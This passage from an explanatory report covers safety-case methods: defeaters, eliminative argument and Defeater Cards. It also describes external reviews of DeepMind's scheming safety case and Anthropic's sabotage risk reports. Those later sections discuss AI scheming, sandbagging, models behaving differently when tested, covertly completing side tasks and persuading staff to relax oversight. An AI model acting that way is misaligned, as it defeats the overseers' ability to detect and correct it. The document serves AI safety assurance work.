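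Jackson and colleagues add that it is circular to estimate the risks of language models by asking language models. As models become more capable and more aware of how people evaluate them, their estimates may become biased in ways that are hard to detect without independent data. The one low estimate in the 2025 experiment concerned scheming by models. It may well have been reasonable, but the procedure gave no way to check.

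### How much evidence is enough?

Bloomfield and Rushby's software, Clarissa/ASCE, lets users mark a piece of evidence as "accepted" when they judge that its weight exceeds a threshold, which the users have to choose. Barrett and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby also do not explain how to obtain the probabilities, and suggest that both choices depend on the system and how dangerous it is.

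A single threshold for the weight of evidence would not work for all claims. On Good's measure, an assessor who wants to be 99 per cent confident needs evidence weighing 2.0 if she starts at 50 per cent, but 2.9 if she starts at 10 per cent. Keynes's measure would be even less suitable, because a threshold of 0.31 would force an assessor who starts at 50 per cent to reject a conclusive proof. A more useful rule would set the confidence the assessor must reach and require her to justify her starting confidence.

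Some industries agree in advance on the evidence they require. The aviation guideline DO-178C, for example, calls for more rigorous work on more critical software. According to Barrett and colleagues, frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must decide for themselves how much evidence is enough. If they choose the threshold after seeing the results, they can pick one that their evidence already just meets. A reviewer should therefore ask when the developers chose the threshold, as well as why.

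## How are doubts recorded, tested and settled?

A defeater is a recorded doubt about a particular claim, piece of evidence or reasoning step in a safety case. Either a developer or an assessor may raise one. For example, if a reviewer suspects that the developers chose their threshold to fit their results, somebody has to write that doubt down before anyone can answer it.

### Three ways to attack an argument

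The philosopher John Pollock studied reasoning in which good premises support a conclusion that new information may later overturn. He called such information a defeater and distinguished two kinds, rebutting and undercutting. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, apply his distinction to safety cases and add undermining defeaters, a kind they take from Henry Prakken. They illustrate all three with an argument adapted from Toulmin, "Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen":

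- A rebutting defeater attacks the conclusion. Harry has renounced his British citizenship, so he is not a citizen wherever he was born.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence or another premise. Harry was actually born in London.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from premise to conclusion. Harry was born in Bermuda, but his parents were foreigners who had not settled there, and birth in Bermuda does not make the child of such parents a citizen.

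Only the rebutting defeater shows that the conclusion is false. If Harry's parents were foreigners, his birthplace is no longer a reason to think he is a British citizen, but he may still have become one by living in Britain long enough.

Developers can use the distinction to decide what kind of repair they need. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, considers a claim that a system is reliable because a program that inspects code found no errors. An undermining doubt is that the program missed some of the errors it was meant to find. An undercutting doubt is that the system fails because of timing or a badly designed screen, problems that such programs cannot detect. Running a better inspection program would address the first doubt, but the second requires a different kind of evidence.

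### From a first note to a decision

The missing fire hazard in the lift example illustrates the procedure for handling doubts in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024). A reader who feels uneasy about the side-claim that the listed hazards are the only ones attaches a note to it that reads "I think there's something missing here". The note can be this vague at first, but the safety case is unfinished until somebody deals with it.

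A developer then investigates and replaces the note with a more specific doubt, that the lift may open its doors on a burning floor. The developer builds a small argument, called a subcase, beneath this doubt, with evidence for or against it.

If a test shows that the lift already ignores calls once the fire alarm sounds, the developers have refuted the doubt and the original argument stands. They can keep the doubt and its subcase as a comment for later readers who have the same worry.

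If the lift does stop at the burning floor, the developers have confirmed the doubt and must change the safety case, and probably the lift. They might connect the lift to the fire alarm so that it returns to the ground floor, and add fire to the list of hazards. They then either mark the doubt as addressed and explain what they changed, or rewrite the doubt's subcase to show that the doubt no longer applies.

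Goodenough and colleagues point out that developers can also narrow the claim. If a system fails in freezing weather, they can claim only that it works above freezing and tell users not to switch it on in the cold. That is reasonable if users can follow the instruction, but a claim that a lift is safe except in a fire would be of little help to someone already inside when a fire starts.

Goodenough lists another response: showing that the unfavourable evidence is wrong. The testers may have misread the result, for example, but motivated reasoning can also lead developers to respond this way.

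The remaining possibility is to leave the flaw in place and accept it as a residual doubt, which requires an assessment of the risk.

### How one doubt affects the rest of the argument

A large safety case may contain many doubts at different stages, so developers need to know which claims each one affects. Bloomfield and colleagues give every claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. "Unsupported" means that the argument has not established the claim either way. The main rules are:

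- An assumption that the developers have declared and justified counts as true. A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported.
- A claim that rests on subclaims is true if all of them and the side-claim are true. Otherwise it is unsupported.
- An ordinary defeater, which they call exploratory, makes its target unsupported if the defeater is true or still open. If it is false, it has no effect. A defeater aimed at a reasoning step or at evidence affects the claim above.
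- An exact defeater, which negates its target, makes the target false when the defeater is true, and true when the defeater is false. While it is unsupported, so is the target.

An exploratory defeater may only call its target into question, so sustaining the defeater does not make the target false. For example, the defeater "The load test was of the lift next door" is a good reason to stop relying on the test, but it does not show that this lift's brake is bad.

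The table shows the lift example at five stages. The defeater, "the list of hazards omits fire", points to the side-claim that the list is complete. The three original subclaims are true at the start.

| Stage | Defeater | Side-claim | Top claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has raised the doubt | None | True | True |
| A reader notes it | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| A fire drill confirms it | True | Unsupported | Unsupported |
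| The developers change the lift and the list | False | True | True |
| The brake later fails a load test | False | True | Unsupported |

The top claim has the same value in the second and third stages, but in the second somebody has to investigate the doubt, and in the third somebody has to change the lift. Readers can tell which is needed from the defeater's value.

In the fourth stage, the developers attach an exact defeater, "the list includes fire", to the original defeater and support it with the revised list. They also add a subclaim that the new fire controls work. An exploratory defeater would not have been enough, because it would have made the original defeater unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still blocks its target. This follows from Bloomfield and colleagues' rules, though they do not state it when they recommend refuting one defeater with another.

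In the last stage, "the brake holds a full car" has become false. It was a subclaim of "the risk of the car falling is acceptably low", so that claim and the top claim are now unsupported, but not false. The original step was only that the risk is low if the ropes and the brake are both good, which leaves open what follows if the brake is bad. A second brake might still keep the risk low, but the developers would have to argue that separately.

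Concluding that the risk must be high would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. If A implies B and A is false, B may still be true. Evidence can show directly that a claim is false, as the load test did here, but this does not show that the claim above it is false.

These rules are deliberately crude. The software treats every defeater as one that a person has already judged to matter, so a frivolous defeater blocks the top claim just as a serious one does. Developers therefore have to answer all doubts, which is useful when people would rather ignore them.

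The scheme also traces the effects of doubts only upwards through the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a doubt near the top, such as one about what "safe enough" means, might call into question everything below it. They think no calculation could determine which parts of the argument to revise. Goal Structuring Notation has a similar way to record challenges, but leaves their effects on the rest of the argument to expert judgement. When the 2024 paper came out, Clarissa/ASCE could not yet handle false claims, so part of the scheme had not been implemented.

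### Arguing by elimination

Some engineers build the whole safety case out of doubts. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 objected to scientists drawing general conclusions from lists of favourable instances. To find the cause of heat, he wanted them to also collect similar cases without heat, then reject every explanation that did not fit.

The twentieth-century philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made the method more precise. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) retells Cohen's example of Karl von Frisch's experiments on whether bees can distinguish colours. Von Frisch trained bees to find sugar on a blue card, then varied the shape and smell of the food source, among other things, to see whether something besides colour was guiding them back. Repeating the same trial would not have ruled out smell, however often the bees returned.

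Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein brought this approach to safety cases, where refuting the possible reasons against a claim became known as eliminative argumentation. The example in Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, concerns the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that its markings are unambiguous. An ordinary safety case might stop at two pieces of evidence, a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. Goodenough and colleagues ask what could be wrong with each and list six doubts:

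- The experts may have reviewed an old design.
- The review may have been carelessly done.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials to expose an ambiguity.
- The people in the trials may have been untypical users.
- The conditions of use may have been untypical.

They treat the first four doubts as settled and the last two as open, and write the result as 4|6, read "four out of six". They stop raising doubts about a statement when they consider it so obvious that no further doubt is credible.

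The evidence is the same as in the ordinary case, but in this approach a successful test counts only once the developers can name the doubt it removes. They can also see from the list that the next step is to try the keypad with different users under different conditions.

However, refuting every doubt on a list establishes the claim only if the list is complete. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate eliminative argumentation with a newly fitted electric light. They attach the exact defeater "the light is faulty" to the claim that the light works, then refute the reasons it might be faulty, such as a bad bulb, switch or wiring. Under their own rules, this leaves "the light is faulty" unsupported but does not prove it false, because a light with a good bulb, switch and wiring could still be faulty for another reason.

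To close the gap, the argument needs another premise, that if the light were faulty, one of the listed faults would be the cause. The argument then becomes that the bulb, switch and wiring are good and nothing else can go wrong. The developers could have written this positive argument from the start, and it contains the same kind of completeness claim as "these are the only hazards".

*The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026), the abstract of a philosophy talk, notes that influential eliminative arguments have repeatedly failed because of alternatives that their proponents could not have foreseen. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), who support using the method in engineering, also acknowledge in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* that listing doubts does not by itself cure confirmation bias, because it replaces the question of whether the subclaims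 are sufficient with the question of whether anyone has missed a doubt.

The advantage of eliminative argumentation therefore lies in what it prompts people to look for. In 2018, the software company BlackBerry QNX used the method to certify an operating system that it had previously certified with ordinary safety cases. The company's impression was that the method made the case "more honest", but it gives no measurement of this.

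### Defeaters, elimination or a full counter-case?

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a positive case with doubts attached. The developers argue that the lift is safe and use exploratory defeaters to criticise the argument as they work on it. In the finished case, they have refuted or formally accepted every defeater, and a reader can follow the main argument without the defeaters. In an eliminative case, the refutations are the main argument, so the reader can't skip them.

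People disagree about whether assessors should see the old defeaters. One of Bloomfield's colleagues says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Assessors who read the developers' answers first may also find it harder to think of their own objections. But assessors may want to know whether the developers considered a particular worry and how they dealt with it. Clarissa/ASCE lets users show or hide the defeaters, so an assessor could read the main argument first and the defeaters afterwards.

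A counter-case is more demanding to write. Its author argues that the lift is unsafe and tries to make the argument succeed, whereas in an eliminative case the author starts from the same statement and tries to refute it. According to Murugesan and colleagues, Assurance 2.0 uses counterclaims and counter-cases to search for defeaters and so reduce confirmation bias.

To show that the lift is safe, the developers must establish that every hazard is under control. The author of a counter-case has to establish only that one hazard is not, and can concentrate on the weakest part of the positive case. If the counter-case succeeds, the developers can record its conclusion as an exact defeater, which makes the top claim false and not merely unsupported.

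A counter-case can also connect doubts that look harmless separately. Suppose a lift's brake is slightly worn but within its limits, and a café has opened on the top floor, so the car is full more often. A reviewer who examines each claim in turn might accept both facts, but someone trying to describe how the car could fall would have a reason to consider them together.

Writing a counter-case as a second argument takes extra work, and its value depends heavily on who writes it. A failed counter-case may show only that its author did not try very hard, and developers who want approval could write a weak one and then point to its failure.

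### When may a doubt remain?

Bloomfield and Rushby allow developers to accept a residual doubt if they can justify ignoring it. The developers must consider how likely they are to be wrong about the doubt and the worst that could happen if they are. The combined risk must be below a threshold for concern. There are four categories:

| Category | Meaning | May it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt poses a risk above the threshold | No. The developers must remove it or reduce the risk |
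| Minor | A single doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Only if the whole group is manageable |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts whose number and combined severity are below the threshold | Yes |
| Negligible | Many similar doubts, each trivial, are together below the threshold | Yes |

As an example of minor doubts, they describe an automatic code checker that cannot decide some questions, which people must then review by hand. "10 might be OK, but not 100", they write. Suppose, using invented figures, that each hand-reviewed question leaves a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident, and the threshold is one in 50,000. Ten such questions add up to at most one in 100,000, which is acceptable, but a hundred could add up to one in 10,000, five times the threshold. Warnings about code style might be negligible however many there are.

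"Manageable" is therefore a judgement about a whole group of minor doubts, not a level of severity between minor and negligible. To make that judgement, somebody has to keep count of minor doubts across the entire safety case. If different teams each accept ten without telling one another, nobody may notice that the total is too high.

Bloomfield and Rushby let developers set the threshold, but developers also have to estimate the risk. That estimate can be impossible to make for the doubts that matter most, and Barrett and colleagues' argument about monitoring for unknown cyberattacks became circular at this step.

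The rules count an accepted, or residual, doubt as false, just as if someone had refuted it, so the top claim becomes true either way. Anyone relying on that result should also read the list of accepted doubts.

### Does refuting a doubt raise confidence?

Under the rules for true, false and unsupported claims, refuting a doubt, or defeater, only returns the argument to its state before the doubt was raised. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes this effect as binary, since a defeater under these rules either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged.

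Goodenough and colleagues disagree, defining confidence by the number of doubts developers have identified and removed. A claim with four of six doubts settled (4|6) therefore gains confidence when someone settles a fifth. In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby also thought that confidence should depend on the number and severity of the doubts developers had considered and dealt with. But *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the counting method does not define how much confidence increases each time.

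Ordinary probability suggests that both sides can be right. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident in a brake, and 4 of her 10 percentage points of doubt come from the possibility of worn springs. If measurements rule out worn springs, her confidence rises to 0.90/0.96, or about 94 per cent.

Now suppose she is 90 per cent confident but has never thought about the springs. When a colleague mentions them, she gives worn springs a 4 per cent chance, so her confidence falls to 0.90 × 0.96, or about 86 per cent. When the measurements rule out worn springs, her confidence returns to 90 per cent. Refuting a doubt raises her confidence above her original figure only if that figure already allowed for the doubt.

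The size of a doubt also matters. If worn springs had accounted for only a tenth of a percentage point of her doubt, ruling them out would have raised her confidence from 90 to 90.1 per cent. Settling twenty doubts of that size would help less than settling the doubt about the springs in the first example.

A simple count hides this difference. Graydon objects that it also departs from Cohen's method, where the notation *i*|*n* was a rank. Cohen put the circumstances most likely to overturn a hypothesis first, and each test included all the earlier ones. A hypothesis at 4|6 had therefore survived the four most dangerous circumstances. On Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's count, a score of 4|6 may leave the two most dangerous doubts unresolved. Cohen considered and rejected counting successful trials, partly because one test can be more searching than several others.

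Goodenough and colleagues recognise much of this. Their 2012 report describes a small program with four blocks of code and two possible routes through them. One successful test runs three of the blocks and follows one of the routes. If the developers list a doubt for each block, the test settles three out of four, but if they list one for each route, the same test settles one out of two. The researchers conclude that such scores cannot be compared between arguments, and they are more interested in which doubts remain than in the total.

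Diemert and colleagues express confidence in words instead of counts. In their example, the doubt is that a sorting program contains a defect. Inspecting and testing the code give moderate confidence that it has none, and adding a mathematical proof gives high confidence. The developers must explain why each combination of evidence deserves its label. This still relies on judgement, but a reviewer can question the explanation more easily than a bare count such as 4|6.

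### Weak doubts and Defeater Cards

If people judge a safety case by the number of doubts it answers, its developers have a reason to list easy ones. The keypad's developers could add 20 trivial doubts, refute them all and raise their score from 4|6 to 24|26. They would still not know whether they had tested the keypad on typical users. Developers could do this without meaning to deceive anyone, because easy doubts also come to mind with little effort.

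*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "defeater hacking" for deliberately mishandling doubts, such as by leaving out serious doubts or misclassifying them. The paper reviews 46 papers on safety cases and related kinds of documentation, and sets out 16 criteria for recording a doubt properly. It also notes that several published defeaters amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work".

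Their response is a standard form, the Defeater Card, with basic details such as a version number and status, followed by six questions:

- What claim or evidence does the doubt challenge, and how did it come to light?
- Why does it matter, what does it assume, and how severe and likely is it?
- Who raised or assessed it, and what expertise or software did they use?
- When does the problem arise, and how often?
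- Where in the system, and under what conditions, does it apply?
- How will the developers deal with it, how reliable is their solution, and what risk will remain?

A trivial doubt can still get a card, but whoever writes it must state the doubt's severity and likelihood and give a reason for including it. A reviewer can then sort the cards and see that 20 of the 26 hardly matter. Developers must also give reasons on the form when they dismiss a doubt, so they cannot just mark an awkward one as closed.

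In one of the two worked examples, a drone combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety case relied on the assumption that using more than one sensor made detection more reliable. The card records that badly calibrated sensors can make the combined result worse, and that the drone sometimes switches between "avoid" and "ignore". The developers propose to stop the camera from pointing too near the sun, but this is not possible on every model, so the card lists missed aircraft as a remaining risk and the doubt stays open.

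The same card shows that filling in every field does not guarantee sound reasoning. It treats the drone's delay of more than 1.5 seconds before it started avoiding an obstacle as a breach of a two-second limit, but such a delay may still be within the limit. It also gives the problem's frequency as 15 per cent of 100 missions, while the severity entry mentions delays on two out of eight flights, and it doesn't explain how these figures are related. A reader can spot these discrepancies because the card puts the figures on one page, whereas a one-line defeater would have given the reader nothing to check.

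Gohar and colleagues accept that developers could still manipulate the cards. The people seeking approval may be the ones who rate a doubt's severity, and they can leave out a doubt by not filling in a card for it. The researchers suggest generating doubts automatically from logs and records of past failures, setting formal criteria for completeness and bringing in outside assessors. They have published 12 more cards, covering seven systems, but have not yet studied how developers and reviewers use the cards.

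## Who should look for the flaws, and what does an outside review find?

Gohar and colleagues want outside assessors to check how developers handle doubts. Outsiders have less reason to want the system approved, but they usually know less about it than its developers and often arrive after the main design decisions. Barrett and colleagues therefore propose a procedure in which people increasingly distant from the project look for flaws in the safety case.

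### From the team to outsiders

The procedure has a preparatory step and three rounds of challenge:

- Before work starts, the organisation assembles a team with varied backgrounds. For a case about cyberattacks, it needs at least cybersecurity experts, safety engineers and specialists in frontier AI.
- The team holds regular sessions in which members attack their own argument and record each weakness as a defeater.
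- The organisation appoints one or more internal challengers, who are experts on its staff but have not helped to build the case.
- Outsiders then examine the case. They may work for testing organisations or government agencies, or they may be independent researchers whom the company pays for each flaw they find.

After each round, the developers repair the case before the next group sees it, so the outsiders should spend less time on mistakes the team could have found itself.

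Barrett and colleagues suggest three aids for the team's own sessions. The team can use a language model to look for reasons to doubt the argument. It can also hold a pre-mortem, in which members suppose that the safety case has failed and ask why it most likely did, which makes it easier to voice a worry without seeming disloyal. The third aid is a checklist that pairs each question with an example of a change it might prompt. In the example for confirmation bias, a team notices that it has tested a model's hacking ability on an unusually hard task, which even a dangerous model might fail, and replaces it with an easier one. In the example for the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long work will take, a team talks to safety engineers at another company and doubles its estimate.

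Developers record any doubts that they cannot "readily" address as residual doubts, to be assessed at the end. A team in a hurry could use that wording to leave a significant doubt unresolved. Bloomfield and Rushby do not allow this, however hard the doubt is to remove, so the challengers should examine the list of residual doubts as well as the argument.

Barrett and colleagues support the procedure with reports from practitioners. In one, an outside review of a missile defence system found that the system could launch a missile inadvertently. A participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' different mindset, because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. This is one participant's explanation of one success, and it does not show how often outside reviews miss such dangers.

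### Do opposite biases cancel?

The procedure relies on an analogy with a criminal trial, in which a defence lawyer argues as strongly as possible for the defendant's innocence and a prosecutor argues the other side. Their exchange is a fairly reliable way to reach an accurate verdict. Barrett and colleagues think developers can likewise argue as strongly as they like for their system's safety if opponents try just as hard to find flaws. The two sides' biases should then cancel out, or at least substantially correct each other.

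This is plausible for confirmation bias, which pulls the two sides in opposite directions. But other biases can pull both sides the same way. If everyone has read the same papers about biological weapons, availability bias will draw them all towards that danger and away from dangers nobody has written about. Both sides may also defer to the same famous expert.

The analogy also leaves out important features of a trial. A judge or jury decides who has won, whereas in the staged procedure the developers decide how to repair their own case. Many courts require the prosecution to disclose evidence to the defence, but a company usually chooses what its challengers see. And a court acquits the defendant if the prosecutor fails to prove guilt. If safety cases worked this way, a system would count as safe whenever the challengers ran out of time to prove it unsafe.

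Suppose a safety case has 200 steps, ten of which are faulty, and the challengers have time to examine 40 steps chosen at random. On average, those 40 will include two of the faulty steps. The other eight will go unexamined, however hostile the challengers are, and the developers can still truthfully say that they have dealt with every objection raised.

Reviewers need both access to the evidence and expertise in the system, and more determination to find fault will not make up for a lack of either. Experts who cannot see the test records may be able to say only that something is missing. Challengers who see everything but do not understand the system may raise weak objections that the developers can easily refute.

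### Six outsiders and a case about scheming

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developers' intentions. The company argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its situation. Tests indicate that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both, so by this argument it could not cause severe harm.

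*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outsiders reviewed this argument. Each spent about one day a week on it for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of full-time work for one person. Between them they knew about safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind. Before the project began, one of its researchers explained the intended meaning of the top claim, and near the end the company had a chance to comment on a draft.

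The reviewers used Assurance 2.0 and worked in this order:

1. They read about safety cases, the CAE notation and Assurance 2.0.
2. Each of them read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts.
3. They examined the purpose and scope of the case, then checked its notation and validity. Two reviewers took separate branches of the argument and criticised each other's work.
4. They drew a model of the AI system as it might operate inside the company.
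5. They brainstormed ways in which the system could lead to severe harm and developed four of them.
6. Some weighed the test results while others looked for counterexamples and read the papers that DeepMind had cited.
7. They wrote three counter-cases.

They deliberately set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach they take from Leveson.

### What the reviewers found

Many of the problems began with the top claim. In DeepMind's diagram, the claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text covers only harm through scheming, and the wording in the abstract is "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers understood that DeepMind had made the claim broad on purpose because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the case depends heavily on that oversight.

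The paper does not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind researchers had described it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a definition to continue, so they defined it as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The paper was also unclear about which tools the model could use and whether it would have a memory.

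DeepMind left out the side-claims needed to justify its reasoning steps and attached evidence directly to claims without explaining the connection. The reviewers also objected to the form of the main argument:

severe harm IMPLIES (stealth AND awareness)

NOT stealth OR NOT awareness

therefore NO severe harm

This argument is valid, but it assumes that lacking one ability is enough to prevent harm, which the reviewers doubted. A model with little awareness might find the facts it needs in the instructions people give it. A model with little stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to argue that the model lacked both abilities. That argument would hold even if either ability alone were enough to cause severe harm, but it would fail if a model could cause severe harm with neither.

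The reviewers listed 20 doubts about the argument. DeepMind had already identified ten of them, including the possibility that an AI system could act too fast for human overseers. It still expected the case to hold in the near future, but did not estimate the risk from these doubts or explain why that risk was acceptable. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, this left the top claim unsupported. For these ten doubts, the reviewers' contribution was to insist that DeepMind deal with them.

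### A central premise and two software failures

Another of DeepMind's premises is that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from this that an AI system under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper, only a short assertion that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company.

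They offered two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither case required exceptional stealth, because ordinary controls failed to stop the harmful change.

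The CrowdStrike failure refutes the premise as written, but Knight Capital's loss does not, because it was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with a model that causes harm deliberately. The CrowdStrike example is still relevant because a deliberate fault disguised as an accident might have passed the same controls. Disguising it would take some stealth, but perhaps much less than DeepMind assumed. How much stealth a model would need is still unknown.

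The reviewers had similar doubts about the papers that DeepMind cited on awareness. One paper argues that awareness helps a model deceive people, but also discusses failures that require no awareness. DeepMind cited it for the first point and did not mention the second. Confirmation bias could produce this kind of omission, although the reviewers could not tell what caused it.

### Do the tests measure what matters?

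The tests also gave less support than their number suggested. Of the 11 tests of awareness, nine checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task, so the reviewers counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests provided much support, and that two others provided weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one of those two, on sabotaging decisions, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35 and 56 per cent of the time.

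The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on tasks of this kind, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the underlying abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model does badly on purpose. The tests also mainly examined the language model by itself, while the reviewers described it as one of 11 components in the deployed system, along with memory, tools, monitors, human reviewers and others.

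Their analysis of routes to harm was another check on completeness. In some routes, the model or staff who rely on it too much first weaken safeguards that become important later. Others lead directly to harm through the model's actions or human error. Several require little or no stealth or awareness, so a model could fail all of DeepMind's tests and still be dangerous in those ways.

According to the three counter-cases, DeepMind relied too much on tests, on human oversight and on evidence about the model alone. The objection in the third was that good test scores do not show that a company controls changes to its models or would resist commercial pressure to weaken oversight. None of the counter-cases included an argument that severe harm would happen, which a full counter-case against the top claim would need, so they supported only the conclusion that DeepMind had not established that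 claim.

Some of the criticism also depends on what DeepMind meant the paper for. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether anyone had used it for one. The published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, but the company's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. A research paper would not normally include a full hazard log, and the reviewers praised this one for being unusually explicit about its reasoning. The objections to its central premise apply whether it was meant as research or as support for a deployment decision.

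DeepMind published the case in May 2025 and intended it to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. The review is dated April 2026, so it could improve later safety cases but came too late to affect a decision based on this one.

### Which parts of the review were useful?

One of the simplest steps was for the six reviewers to read the paper separately, and their combined notes already included many of the doubts they later developed. The more experienced reviewers noticed more. When the reviewers returned to these notes at the end of the project, they found significant points that the structured work had not followed up. For example, a model's ability to scheme might be a matter of degree, and a model needs no stealth if nobody is monitoring it.

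The later steps turned many of these early doubts into objections to specific claims, which developers can answer directly. The search for counterexamples also produced the CrowdStrike case. The reviewers recommend counter-cases for finding new doubts and discussing them with developers.

Weighing the evidence with confirmation measures was less successful. The two people who tried it said it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they did not find the results directly useful. They reported no scores because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They recommend the exercise only if time permits. The team did not estimate confidence in the top claim because the argument still had unresolved doubts.

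The reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing material that DeepMind had not supplied, such as a description of the system and an analysis of how it could cause harm. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. But they also saw benefits in doing some of the analysis themselves, because it improved their understanding and because reviewers who form their own view before reading the developer's are less likely to anchor on it.

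They also recommend listing the organisation, not individual employees, as the author of a safety case used for deployment. The organisation takes responsibility for the decision, and its staff may accept criticism more easily if it is not aimed at them personally.

The paper reports no comments from DeepMind on the draft or the findings, so readers cannot tell which objections the company accepts or whether it has unpublished evidence that would answer some of them. The reviewers call their work a first response and would have preferred several exchanges. They also have an interest in the method they favour, because Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, helped to invent Assurance 2.0.

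### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has had much more access to a developer. Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue, mostly in prose, that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the first report, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

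The next such review concerned Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), a small team received the unredacted report on 11 February 2026, along with a draft of Anthropic's internal review. The team could talk to Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR sent a draft of its review on 25 February. Anthropic revised the report within a week, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones.

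METR separately rates the quality of the reasoning, the presentation of the evidence and its own agreement with each claim, so it can agree with a conclusion and still criticise the argument for it. In this review, it agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6's misaligned actions substantially enabling a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but it found significant problems in the reasoning. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave differently.

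Through its access, METR also learned of problems that an outsider could not have found by reading the public report. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had become much better at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments had errors nobody had caught.

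METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is some evidence against obvious dangers but much weaker evidence against sabotage, which Anthropic defines as action that contributes to a catastrophe later.

### One survey, two reviews

Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five at first gave answers that suggested it might, or already could. After contacting those five, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

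In its sabotage review, METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured the five survey respondents, but it accepted that all of them had changed their answers. METR returned to the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. When it published the review in May, METR (2026) explained that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The earlier reviewers had missed this error despite having unusually good access.

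METR also found that the survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who thought the chance was 45 per cent and one who thought it was zero would have given the same answer. The survey's title described it as a test of whether the model had reached a particular danger level, and a heading asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might encourage employees to understate what the model could do. It recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an option for a chance below 1 per cent.

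METR also questioned what the survey could establish even if the answers were right. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. But progress could still speed up dramatically if AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction. Better survey data would not fix this problem, because the conclusion does not follow from the premise.

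METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on several months of public use with no credible reports that the model had automated dangerous research. It did not think the report's evidence was adequate to establish that conclusion. Like Alice with her stopped clock, Anthropic could have been right without giving sufficient reasons.

### The price of access

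METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication of either of METR's 2026 reviews but did not use it. During the sabotage review, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's training, which it says did not affect its main conclusions. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that each review was under way, so people might have noticed if one had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

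DeepMind's reviewers, by contrast, worked from published papers and had to guess at much of what they needed to know. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper on independent checks of AI companies, argues that meaningful assurance requires access to non-public information. It also warns that developers can substantially influence when such assessments take place, what they cover and whether they are published.

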